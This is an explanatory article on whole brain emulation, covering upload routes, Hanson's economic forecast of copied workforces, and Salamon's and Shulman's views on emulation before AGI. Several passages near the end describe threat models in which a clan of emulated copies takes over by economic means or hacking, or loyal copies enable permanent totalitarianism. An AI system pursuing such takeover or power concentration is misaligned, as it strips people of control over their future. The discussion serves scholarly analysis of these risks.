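# Whole brain emulation: how competition and the order of development bear on the choice of upload route

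## Emulations and the routes to making them

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to think, learn and act as its owner would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The informal name for whole brain emulation is uploading, and "an upload" can mean either a person's emulation or the act of making it. In the most discussed method, scan-and-copy, machines image the whole brain and a computer rebuilds it in software. Present imaging methods destroy the brain. In gradual replacement, artificial parts take over from the brain step by step while the person stays alive.

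People disagree about which of these routes to favour, and the routes may not become available at the same time. Suppose a firm can scan one willing worker, and run as many copies of her as it has computers for, years before gradual replacement works for anyone. Whether it would still matter which route people campaign for depends partly on how large a lead the firm would gain, whether AI had already taken the work, and what exactly the firm would have made.

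The technical programme goes back to a workshop held in May 2007 by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned its discussions into a roadmap of the scanning, modelling and computing that an emulation would need. The idea is older. The physicist J. D. Bernal imagined replacing brain cells with synthetic ones in 1929, and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote the first careful technical analysis in 1989. The roadmap is mostly about engineering because the workshop deliberately left out economics, ethics and personal identity.

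### Emulation, simulation and AI

Sandberg and Bostrom take the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level operations. A simulation, in their usage, matches only the outward results. Their formal version treats a brain as a system with a state x(t) that changes under a rule f and produces outputs under a rule g, given inputs I:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

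A second system simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if it also follows the same internal rule, f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No model of a brain could pass the strict test for long, because brains are probably chaotic and tiny differences at the start would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation of a person would then say something that person might have said, but would not predict what they will say tomorrow.

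The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

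A model of a generic human brain also falls short, because it doesn't reproduce any particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom include such a model in their ladder of success criteria as the "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning. Next comes the individual emulation, whose activity resembles that of one particular brain more than any other and which keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. Above that they place three unranked criteria: the emulation can fill a human social role such as a job, it is conscious, and it is the same person as the original. Of these three, the firm in the example above needs only the social role, while someone hoping to outlive her body needs the emulation to be conscious and to be the same person as her.

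How much of a brain makes it "whole" is a matter of convention; Zanichelli and colleagues set the bar at 90% of the neurons.

Purpose-built AI is AI that people design and train without copying any particular brain, though it can still borrow ideas from neuroscience. Partial emulation falls between whole brain emulation and purpose-built AI. It is software that reproduces some of what makes brains capable without reproducing a whole person. Examples range from a working model of one animal's retina to a general learning method taken from the cortex, which would be far more consequential. Sandberg and Bostrom mention such a method as a way in which emulation research might help AI. Partial results are likely to come before whole brain emulation because, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out, getting some of a brain's capabilities into a computer is much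 easier than getting all of them.

### Three ways to upload a brain

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, divides the routes into destructive, gradual and nondestructive uploading.

His example of destructive uploading is serial sectioning. Technicians freeze a brain and work through it layer by layer, recording the neurons, the other relevant components and the connections among them. They load this record into a computer model that includes the behaviour of neurons. Laboratories that map the brains of small animals already follow the first half of this outline. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image the sections with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes.

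This process destroys the original brain, and philosophers dispute whether the person survives. The emulation is a set of computer files, so as soon as one works, a thousand copies can run if there are enough machines. The first run can also come long after the scan, which Chalmers calls delayed uploading. A brain preserved at death could in principle be kept until the rest of the technology arrives.

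Chalmers describes a gradual uploading procedure called nanotransfer. A tiny device attaches to one neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour and records its connections. Once the imitation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron and the procedure moves on to the next, until no biological neurons are left. This also destroys the original brain, but the person keeps functioning throughout, which is why Chalmers considers it the safest form of uploading.

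Gradual replacement postpones copying until near the end of the process, because there is no complete description to duplicate while part of the brain is still unread tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom note that once only the artificial system remains, its owner can move the stored information elsewhere. Even then, how easily it can be copied depends on the hardware. Chalmers allows that the replacements might be silicon circuits in the skull or might run on an outside computer linked by radio. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an early analysis of the economics, Robin Hanson makes cheap copying conditional on wiring that lets someone read a brain's state out and write it in. A person with sealed circuits in her skull could be fully artificial and still hard to copy. A deliberate choice of hardware could therefore postpone copying further, though nothing in the route rules it out permanently.

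Nondestructive scanning reads out a living brain in enough detail to emulate it and leaves the brain intact. It might use brain imaging far sharper than any that exists, or nanotransfer devices that learn what each neuron does and then leave it in place. Chalmers calls the original person BioDave and the emulation DigiDave. BioDave keeps his body, while DigiDave is software that anyone with the files can copy as soon as it runs. This route resembles the destructive one in how the emulation can be copied, but the volunteer risks much less by agreeing to it.

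Chalmers also discusses a more speculative method, reconstructive uploading, in which a very capable AI rebuilds a person from brain scans, writings, video and other people's testimony. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that a record of someone's experiences and actions could be enough to rebuild them. They estimate that a lifetime's recording comes to less than 2 × 10^14 bits, while a brain has at least 10^14 synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), each with its own strength and its own place in a connection matrix of 10^22 elements. A reconstruction from written and filmed records alone would be closer to the diary model than to an emulation.

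### Computing power, brain data and a functional model

Every route needs three things. The first is enough computing power to run the emulation at a useful speed along with a real or virtual body. The second is data about the particular brain. The third is a functional model, which is the set of rules for how neurons respond to their inputs and change over time.

Emulating a brain does not require understanding how it produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that a complete database of the brain's parts, together with the local rules for how they change from moment to moment, would be enough. Hanson compares the task to porting a program to a new computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without knowing why the program works.

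The rules themselves are indispensable, however. The 2026 forum essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* likens a scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, the stored numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. By the essay's estimate, a human brain has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and at roughly 100 bits per synapse its wiring comes to about two petabytes. This data records which cells connect and how strongly, but without rules for what a cell does when a signal arrives, a computer has nothing to compute. A perfect functional model without a scan is equally useless for uploading, because it describes neurons in general rather than a particular person's brain.

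In 1986, researchers published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Schons reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that sceptics complain there is still no convincing digital worm. Sandberg and Bostrom gave part of the explanation in 2008. The worm's neurons are too small to measure easily, and their electrical behaviour was still not known in detail. Newer models join the wiring to a virtual body and reproduce some of the worm's movements, though Schons describes their behaviour as limited and often inaccurate.

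More imaging of the same sort will not close the gap by itself, because electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but little of the chemistry that sets how strongly a synapse acts. Zanichelli and colleagues add that fitting a model to structure alone leaves many of its parameters undetermined. Recordings of living neurons can narrow them down, ideally made while an experimenter switches particular cells on and off. Scan-and-copy therefore has to combine a dead brain's structure with rules learned from other, living tissue. Nanotransfer would collect both together, one neuron at a time, while the original cell is still there to check the imitation against.

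The three inputs also trade off against one another. A model that treats each neuron as a simple unit needs relatively little computing power, but researchers have to know which details they can safely leave out. A model that follows the chemistry inside each cell requires fewer assumptions about which details matter, but far more computing power and data. Most participants in the 2007 workshop expected the right level of detail to lie somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom treat the existence of any such level as an assumption. They write that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if events at the smallest scales always affected behaviour.

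### The frozen emulation

A functional model can be good enough to run a brain without enabling it to learn. The forum essay groups changes in the brain by how long they take. Neurons respond to their inputs within milliseconds. Synapses strengthen or weaken for up to a few seconds, and undergo longer-lasting changes over minutes to hours. Over days to weeks, the brain grows new connections and prunes old ones. Neuroscientists understand the fast processes much better than the slow ones, in part because the microscopes that can resolve a synapse destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot image it twice.

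A frozen emulation includes the fast processes but omits the slow ones. Its connections do not change, so it cannot learn or form lasting memories. It might follow a sentence to the end, since activity can keep circulating through fixed wiring for a while, but by the essay's estimate its behaviour would stay plausible for only seconds or minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues would not call it an emulation, because their minimum standard includes full plasticity, with connections that grow and disappear.

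A less obvious failure lies in between, where the emulation learns, but by slightly wrong rules. The essay compares the likely result to long-term drug use. The person would be recognisable, but with altered learning, emotions and personality, and would drift further from the original over time. A short test might not reveal the error. A firm that wants a worker for an afternoon could tolerate it, but it would matter a great deal to somebody planning to live as an upload for decades.

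### What changes when a mind is software

The owner or keeper of a working emulation can do things with it that nobody can do with a person, most importantly copy it. Hanson describes reading out the state of one upload and writing it into a second machine while the first keeps running. The two minds are identical at that moment, then diverge as their experiences differ. Both remember the same childhood and training, so a copy of a lawyer can practise law immediately, with no upbringing or schooling to pay for. A copy clan is a group of emulations that are copied from one person and act together. Copies of the same person may not act together, though. Hanson expects some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly.

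Because an emulation's complete state can be stored, the emulation can also be paused and resumed an hour or a century later, with no experience of the gap. A partial precedent is that some people have recovered after near-drowning in cold water temporarily stopped their brain activity. A stored state also serves as a backup if the running version is lost, and it can be sent over an ordinary data link.

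An emulation's speed depends on its hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that early emulations might run slower than a brain if computing power is scarce. Hanson, assuming nanomechanical computers that nobody has built, considers an emulation that runs about 260 times faster than a brain. One day outside would feel to it like more than eight months. The distance between machines also puts some limit on speed. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that if an emulation running at normal speed is spread over several machines, they must be within about 300 kilometres of one another for signals to arrive as quickly as they would in a brain. The same reasoning gives a limit of just over one kilometre at 260 times that speed.

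Whoever controls the computers can run many emulations at human speed or fewer at a faster speed. The computing power available when emulation first works depends on which of the three inputs comes last: computing power, the scan or the functional model. If computing power comes last, the first emulations will be few and slow. If the scan or the functional model comes last, there may already be a hardware overhang, meaning enough suitable computers to run many or fast emulations from the start. An overhang could increase the first-mover advantage, the lasting gain in wealth, numbers or power that goes to whoever has working emulations first.

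Someone else may hold an emulation's files, and could then pause it, restart it from an earlier state or run it without its consent. Hanson worries about stolen copies working as slaves and about torture that leaves no physical evidence, so he expects uploads to be somewhat paranoid about security.

Purpose-built AI is software too, so its owners can already copy it, pause it and run it on faster machines. An upload adds a human being's skills, memories and motives. Hanson's scenario assumes that people learn to port a brain before they can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. If AGI came first, a firm that wanted workers it could copy would not need to scan anybody.

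## The view that competition will choose the first uploads

The economist Robin Hanson, who earlier spent nine years in AI research, assumed the opposite order of events. In his 1994 essay, he supposes that intelligent software is so hard to write that computers match the brain's raw power long before anyone can program them to match its abilities. By then, machines might beat people at many specific tasks, and people might work with elaborate electronic aids, but output would still drop sharply without human workers. Employers would still pay for human labour, and uploading would give them a new way to get it.

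### How copying lowers wages

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has already become an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson assumes that the original is indifferent to having more people like herself around, so she agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers' wages are well above that minimum, the copy doesn't need a gift of money, because she can borrow the price of her computer from an investor and repay it from her earnings.

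The same offer would still be attractive after the first copy, and perhaps after the thousandth. This lawyer would keep accepting it until competition had lowered the wage to the lowest income at which she would agree to another copy. Most uploads might refuse to multiply on such terms, but the wage would still fall if a few accepted and couldn't agree among themselves to keep it high. There would be more lawyers than before, but many existing lawyers would lose their work, and a large fraction of the profession would be copies of one woman.

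Hanson expects several things to slow or limit the spread of uploads through the job market. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so programmers would face competition from them before janitors did. People learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, which takes time, and a large family of near-identical minds might do badly in creative trades.

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson broke the eventual wage for a type of job into three parts:

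w = h + T/N + r

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one emulation, T is the cost of training an emulation for the job, N is the number of trained copies that share that cost, and r is the extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete. When N is large, the training term is close to zero. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book on the same scenario, Hanson estimates that nearly all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware and utility cost by the time firms have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds.

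A factor of four is a loose bound. In a review titled *The Age of Em* (2016), Bayesian Investor complained that "somewhat close to subsistence" could mean 1% above it or 50%, and thought Hanson hinted at the larger figure. The estimate also assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and have not organised to avoid competing with one another, a condition stated in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib (2016). Under that condition, extra pay for talent mostly vanishes too, because the most gifted lawyer is as easy to copy as any other.

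### Selection for people willing to multiply

Falling wages would change which people make up the upload population. Human values evolve slowly because people reproduce slowly, but uploads could multiply as fast as factories built computers for them, and each copy would begin with exactly its parent's values. Hanson therefore expects the population to fill with capable people who will work for little and "value life even when life is hard". Investors would speed this up by looking for such people, because they are the most likely to repay a loan.

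In the long run, selection would favor uploads whose choices brought their whole line of copies the best financial return. Uploads who copied themselves because they liked company would multiply for a while and then run short of money. The winners would also need an unusual attitude to death, because an upload who sees the end of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken party can take gambles that others would refuse.

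Hanson has given several estimates of how few people would supply most of the workforce. The 1994 estimate was the first few dozen uploads. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson 2012) put it at a few hundred people, and in *The Age of Em* the 1,000 most productive clans earn most wages. The change from the first uploads to the most productive ones matters more than the change in number. In the book, the first scans destroy the brains of people at the peak of their careers, and later scans are of younger people who learn better, so a late arrival can still displace an early one by being more useful.

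Cheap copying is enough to concentrate the work in a few clans, but the earliest clans would stay dominant only if something else kept newcomers out. According to the 1994 essay, this could happen if a new upload costs far more than a copy of an old one, or if hardware is so cheap that the first uploads run very fast and accumulate experience. People who upload later by a gradual route would face a crowded market regardless, but it would be closed to them only if one of these conditions held.

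### The mailing-list argument of July 2000

The 1994 essay treats uploading as a single technology. Hanson took up the choice between routes in July 2000, in a mailing-list exchange with Robert Bradbury. Bradbury distinguished a "copyload", made by slicing and imaging a brain, from an "evoload", developed gradually over many years with devices that monitor the living brain. He preferred the evoload. Hanson (2000), in *No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, replied that they should work out what was likely to happen regardless of their efforts before deciding what to push for. He thought somebody would be able to make one upload for less than $1 billion well before advanced nanotechnology existed, and that the profits would ensure somebody did.

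The next day Hanson (2000), in *Corporate Uploads Take Over*, put the case as a premise and a conclusion. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Computers, and the work of turning a scan into efficient software, become cheap enough that an upload costs less than a human worker's wage.
2. Human labour is still highly valued at that point, because strong AI has not arrived.
3. Most individuals cannot afford to upload themselves nondestructively until substantially later.
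4. In the meantime, firms have both the money and the motive, so most of the first uploads are corporate projects.
5. Those uploads fill the available jobs first and have an advantage over everyone who comes after them.

Hanson counted Bradbury's evoload as nondestructive, although gradual replacement destroys the original brain by the end. This makes little difference to the argument, which depends only on there being a period when a firm can afford to scan one person and ordinary people can't yet afford a route they would accept.

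The length of the interval depends on how quickly costs fall. Hanson agreed that a wider range of people might share the jobs if destructive uploading cost $100 billion one day and gradual uploading cost $1,000 the next. If costs fell more gradually, it would at some point become profitable to upload one person and make billions of copies. Copies of the first few dozen uploads might then fill nearly every job before millions of others could afford to upload.

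Bradbury (2000), in the same thread, first objected to the timing. Early hardware would fill a room, and he guessed that 10 to 15 years would pass before running an upload cost less than a person's annual food budget. Meanwhile, public alarm at the economic threat might set off a "Manhattan project" for evoloads. He added that if investors put $1 billion into copyloading while $10 billion went into evoloading, Hanson's premise would be false. He also expected human labour to get cheaper as nanotechnology lowered the cost of living. Finally, he doubted that identical workers would be much use, questioning what anyone would do with 15,000 copies of one accountant and arguing that 3,000 scriptwriters would need 3,000 directors.

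Hanson replied that wages had risen for centuries while computer costs had fallen for decades, and he saw no reason for those trends to reverse without uploads or AI. He thought most tools that make people more productive would do the same for uploads. Upload accountants need only be as good as human accountants to earn as much. He didn't think any preference customers had for services from "real" people would last if a human cost $50,000 a year and an upload cost $500.

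These replies deal well with the worry about falling wages. They are weaker on the race between the two technologies, where Hanson said only that his premise already included the words "substantially before". His conclusion follows if the interval is long, but nothing in the exchange shows that it will be. Bradbury's bottlenecks also limit how many copies of one person a firm can sell, and whether the project is profitable depends on that number.

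### A break-even example

Suppose a firm spends $1 billion scanning one brain and tuning the resulting emulation. It rents out copies at $50,000 a year each, and each costs $500 a year to run. The inputs are illustrative: they are the figures from Hanson's 2000 messages, and none is a forecast. If F is the fixed cost, w the wage and h the running cost, the firm recovers its money within a year when

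N = F / (w − h) = $1,000,000,000 / $49,500 ≈ 20,203 copies.

Bradbury's 15,000 accountants would get there in about 16 months. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Firm's margin per copy per year | Copies needed to break even in one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $49,500 | 20,203 |
| Each copy keeps $25,000 of its wage | $24,500 | 40,817 |
| Competition cuts the wage to $5,000 | $4,500 | 222,223 |
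| Running a copy costs $49,000 | $1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Competition cuts the wage to $1,000 | $500 | 2,000,000 |
| Scanning and tuning cost $100 billion | $49,500 | 2,020,203 |

Gradual replacement, by contrast, requires a separate operation for each person. If a clinic charged $1 million per procedure, again for illustration, treating 20,000 people would cost $20 billion. Scan-and-copy becomes cheaper per worker once the firm runs more than 1,000 copies, and its advantage grows with every further copy. An employer who paid for one procedure and got back $49,500 a year would need about 20 years to recover the money, so the clinic's customers would mostly be people paying to extend their own lives.

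The falling-wage rows show why being first could be valuable. A second firm that scans another accountant has to spend its own billion, then sell into a market where the extra copies push the wage down. If it expects the wage to end up near $1,000, it may stay out. The first firm also has reason to limit its own copies to keep the wage from falling too far. Hanson's third term, r, covers this situation because it is the payoff needed to bring in a competitor.

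### Copying a finished gradual upload

The comparison assumes that the clinic's customer is never copied. But once her brain is wholly artificial, a firm could copy her if her hardware lets a technician read out her state and she consents. If earlier customers had already covered the cost of developing the procedure, the firm could pay the $1 million for hers and break even within a year on only 21 copies. Gradual replacement would then be the better deal for the firm.

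So the gradual route would only delay a copied workforce, though it would let each customer decide whether to join it. The right to refuse does little to protect wages, because Hanson's argument requires only a few people to agree. Those who refuse need not end up poor, however. *Racing toward the spike* (Broderick, 2004) quotes Hanson's view that uploads who limit their copying might turn modest savings into great wealth.

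Consent to a scan may also be cheap. Bradbury said that skilled people would want a significant return for letting anyone copy them, since the copies would drive them out of their own market. But in the example, paying one volunteer $10 million raises the break-even point by about 200 copies. Some people may refuse to be scanned at any price, but the firm needs only one volunteer. Hanson suggested in a footnote to the 1994 essay that many early uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, if the law made it easier to get permission to work on their brains.

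It is harder to say whether the copies themselves would consent. On Econlib, Caplan argued that employers would have every selfish reason to enslave emulations, since they could choose docile people to scan, test a few dozen copies under threat and use the results against all the rest. In the io9 interview, which he gave while still writing the book, Hanson had argued that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence, and that high wages were what attracted slavers in the past. By that reasoning the danger is greatest at the start, because the first uploads in his example cost $500 a year and earn $50,000, and whoever owned them outright could keep the difference. Someone who pays for her own gradual replacement and holds her own files is much safer from enslavement than the first corporate upload.

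### Hardware, law and the value of labour

Expensive hardware would only postpone the outcome Hanson predicts, as long as computers keep getting cheaper and nothing else takes the jobs first. The delay could still affect the choice of route by giving gradual methods time to catch up.

The premise that copying will be legal is weaker. Hal Finney, another participant in the exchange, pointed out in *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over* (Finney, 2000) that uploads with the rights of people would be much less profitable. He added that if uploading kills the person, the law would have to change a great deal before firms could kill people for profit, and that voters who feared for their jobs would more likely restrict uploads. Hanson replied that voters with diversified investments would gain from uploads, and asked how hard other nations would try to stop a country that was getting rich by allowing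 them.

He developed the point about evasion in a debate with the bioethicist James Hughes. In an example from Hanson and Hughes (2006), an upload costs $1 a year to run and the legal wage is $100. An upload who needs 10,000 employees can pay them $1 million a year, or he can secretly run 10,000 copies of himself, who won't complain, for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer in the world that could run an upload efficiently. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise upload wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. Hughes thought that limits on copying were justified and that cheaper surveillance would make them easier to enforce, but he agreed that such limits would need global governance.

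That example describes a world in which uploads already exist and cost almost nothing to run. A ban on making the first one would be easier to enforce because, as Bradbury noted, a project of that size is hard to keep secret. The ban would still have to bind every government able to try. Emlyn (2000), in *Who will have the very first upload?*, suggested that a defence department might make one before any company does. In that case Hanson would be wrong about who makes the first uploads, but competition would still determine the route.

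The most important premise is that human labour is still valuable. If an AI system could do the accountant's work for $400 a year, the wage for that work would fall towards $400. An upload that costs $500 to run would then lose money on every copy, so no number of copies would recover the billion. If AI had taken most jobs but not all, the firm could sell only as many copies as there were jobs left. With 5,000 posts at the old wage, it would break even in about four years, provided AI didn't take those posts first.

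In reply to Bradbury, Hanson conceded that powerful AI might fill the niches before the first upload arrived, and in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* he describes his scenario as what follows if emulations are the first cheap human-level AI. He expected that order because AI was progressing slowly. He had asked experienced researchers how far their own subfields had come in 20 years, and they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human ability, which implied that reaching it would take another two to four centuries. In *The Age of Em* he assumes that AI will be less than halfway there when emulations arrive. Both judgements are at least a decade old and rest on a rate of AI progress that has not lasted.

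If AI comes first, scan-and-copy might still be the first route to work, but companies would no longer have a commercial reason to make thousands of copies of one employee. The remaining customers would include people who want to go on living as uploads. Their views of each route, and what they can afford, would matter much more than in Hanson's scenario.

### Accepting, taxing or delaying uploads

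Although Hanson forecast that competition would choose the first uploads, he still saw a use for policy. In 1994 he advised governments to accept uploads or, at worst, to tax them and compensate the losers. He expected wages to fall but total wealth to grow, and thought people who owned shares or land could stop working and still get richer. He noted that the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if each copy counts as a person.

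He opposed segregating uploads because violence is more common between groups that live apart, and he thought it especially unwise to treat uploads as property. He preferred to speed up the technology rather than delay it, because computers would keep improving while politics held uploading back. The first uploads would then be cheaper to copy and would run faster, which would give them a larger lead over everyone else and make the transition more sudden.

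This advice relies on people having assets and keeping them. Hughes replied that most people had little confidence of coming out ahead, and he favoured a guaranteed basic income and strong measures to slow the transition. Hanson sees a "reasonable hope", with few guarantees, that owners would keep their property, but Caplan thinks even that too strong. On Econlib, he calculated that because emulation generations would pass so quickly, even a 0.5% chance per generation of emulations seizing human property would come to about 40% per calendar year. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* raises a similar doubt about human income and says there is a case for holding off on research until the risks are clearer, though it acknowledges that neuroscience and imaging have many other uses.

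Hanson's case against delay looks weaker when the upload routes are considered separately. Delaying all uploading would give hardware more time to improve, as he feared. Delaying only scan-and-copy, while gradual methods kept improving, would also shorten the interval on which his July 2000 argument depends. The first corporate uploads would start with more computing power but have less time before other people could follow. Whether that made the outcome more equal would depend on whether gradual uploading became affordable faster than computers became cheap.

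## The view that careful developers should aim for an early lead in emulation

In Hanson's forecast, the first uploads go to whoever expects to profit from them. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman considered emulation as a possible way to make AI safer. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and they asked whether people worried about those dangers should try to develop emulation before AGI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on their joint work, Salamon argued that emulated people would probably make the arrival of AGI safer, but she was much less sure that anyone could arrange for them to come first.

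### Emulation as an unstable stage

Salamon did not expect a world of emulations to last. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers who think faster can design it sooner. Owners could also test changes to an emulated brain and copy any that worked onto all their hardware at once. One clan of copies might take over by economic means or by hacking. Or a long period of competition might erode human values, as employers learned to build job skills without the rest of the person.

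The outcomes she considered stable were human extinction, totalitarianism, and a controlled or uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. She thought the present world was unstable too, so she judged emulation by whether passing through it makes a good outcome more likely.

Salamon's main reason for thinking so is that people already know a lot about human minds. An emulation starts with a particular person's values, whereas the designers of a powerful AI have to give it values that would leave people alive, which she compared to threading a needle. She acknowledged that human values can be dangerous, and showed a slide of soldiers marching. But because developers know roughly what to expect, they can prepare much of the safety infrastructure in advance. They could test one emulation repeatedly from the same starting state, then put copies of it into narrow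 roles where its behaviour is predictable. She illustrated this with the Panopticon, a prison designed so that guards can watch any inmate at any time. She called this arrangement dystopian and thought moral objections might rule it out. Even without it, she expected emulations to coordinate more easily than other people, and perhaps to take a longer view because they could live indefinitely.

These advantages mostly depend on having a person's brain stored as files, and gradual replacement would produce those files only at the end of the process, if at all. A developer in a hurry would therefore prefer the same routes as Hanson's profit-seeking firm.

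### Four thousand years of work

Salamon's best-known example is an arms race. She put the United States four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. Suppose a developer has a lead of that size, gets emulation first and has enough spare hardware to run its researchers a thousand times faster than a biological brain. Before the rival catches up, they have

4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

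in which to design safety measures. At a hundredfold speed, which she also mentioned, they would have 400. Without the extra time, each side in such a race has a reason to neglect safety in order to finish sooner.

Only thinking would speed up, because laboratory work and computer runs would take as long as before. A month-long training run would feel like about 83 years to an emulated researcher waiting for the result, and only 48 such runs would fit one after another into a four-year lead. Salamon saw an advantage in computers seeming slow to emulations. She cited a joke by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Emulations would speed up as computers did, so they could keep better track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. But while they would have a great deal of time for theory and checking, they would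 have very little more than anyone else for trial and error. If making AI safe depends mostly on experiments with large systems, the 4,000 years would be worth much less than 4,000 years of ordinary research.

She said that whether emulation can be made to come first was "the part that I'm most uncertain about". She thought it would be hard to change the pace of hardware. Engineers could automate more of brain imaging, and funders could put more money into computational neuroscience, which she expected to be the bottleneck. But progress in all of these areas also speeds up AI that borrows from the brain, and she did not know whether emulation or that kind of AI would gain more. She concluded only that accelerating emulation was worth investigating. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but it objects to what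 the research would give AI developers before one is built.

### Groups of copies that accept deletion

A careful developer would also need to know what its emulations might turn into. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour "superorganisms", copy clans whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves individually for the group's aims.

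The advantage comes from being able to delete workers who do not object. An operator regularly saves an emulation's state and finds the moment when it was most productive. For each short task, the operator starts a fresh copy from that moment and deletes it afterward, so no copy works tired, bored or distracted. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The operator could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best students as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape either arrangement.

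Shared aims would also help with pricing. If an improved worker copies itself freely, its wage falls to subsistence and whoever paid for the improvement earns little. Members of a superorganism could limit their own copying without needing patents or courts.

Shulman gave several reasons to think that some people would accept deletion. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. The survey is only indirect evidence, because it was about a single successor, while a member of a superorganism would be deleted to make room for other copies. People who think of deletion as death might still be willing to die for a cause, as soldiers are. Even someone who cares only about her own descendants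 has a reason to make them loyal to one another. If she creates two copies and cares about both equally, she'll do best if each cares about the other as much as about itself.

Once wages are near subsistence, a small advantage is enough for one line of emulations to outbid the others for hardware. A country could forbid the practice, but it would soon fall far behind in the kind of economy Shulman considered, which might double every few weeks. He also compared how two kinds of society might view a nuclear war in which a first strike could wipe out the enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. Ordinary people would regard those deaths as a catastrophe, while a superorganism that could rebuild its hardware from the spoils would treat them much like the deletion and replacement it carries out every day.

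### Treaties, police and tyranny

The same loyalty could solve problems that ordinary governments cannot. Shulman imagined a police force of copies made from one saved state whose loyalties examiners had tested exhaustively. Each copy would work only briefly before a fresh one replaced it, so its views would have no time to drift. There could be as many of these officers as other residents.

His most detailed proposal is for enforcing a treaty between two states that distrust each other, each run by a different superorganism. Joint teams, with copies from both sides, inspect everyone for violations. They run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and every member has an independent way to raise the alarm. They can send only short, public messages, which makes it hard to smuggle out secrets. The operators also return them regularly to their saved states, which erases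 any military secrets they have seen. Each state can then let the inspectors in without revealing information that would help its rival attack. Repeated on a larger scale, such agreements could produce what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority able to solve the world's main coordination problems. A singleton could stop emulations from competing to make ever riskier changes to their own minds.

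Shulman wrote that a police force that never wavers could uphold either a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarianism, and that superorganisms make it easier for one group with objectionable values to take over the world. He suggested selecting, testing and cultivating early emulations for benevolence, before competition had changed them. That would give whoever makes the first emulations great influence over everybody else's future. A careful developer has a strong reason to want to be first, but people outside the project would have to trust that its intentions are good.

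### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but in his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he denied that shared values are an easy way to obtain them. He observed that the parts of a brain or the members of a team share values closely, but that the members of a species or nation share them much less. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may also diverge, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort. He doubted that a mind stores its values in a small separate file that an operator could copy into every part of the system.

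He had two objections to the specific methods. First, a clan that allows only brief copies of one central emulation loses most of what those copies learn, because there may be no easy way to merge many specialised minds back into one. The emulation that is best on average may also be worse at each job than a specialist. Second, genes and culture have already shaped people to work in loyal teams, so breeding emulations for total devotion would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

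Hanson thought property and contracts could achieve most of the same gains. An emulation can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, including that the copy's life ends when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations will need enforceable property rights anyway to protect them from theft and enslavement by other clans, and extending those rights to dealings within a clan would cost little more. Hanson expected one emulation to be trained intensively and copied for a range of tasks, and he accepted that those copies could coordinate somewhat more easily, but he saw no reason for that coordination to grow to the scale of a civilisation.

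Hanson's argument is a good answer to the claim that superorganisms would dominate a market. It is weaker against Shulman's police force, because a government needs its officers to be obedient rather than the most innovative workers in the economy, and it can tolerate some inefficiency. Contracts also need an enforcer, and Shulman's worry is partly about who would control it. Even if Hanson is right about firms, a developer that got emulation years before anyone else could staff its own enforcement with copies made from one saved state.

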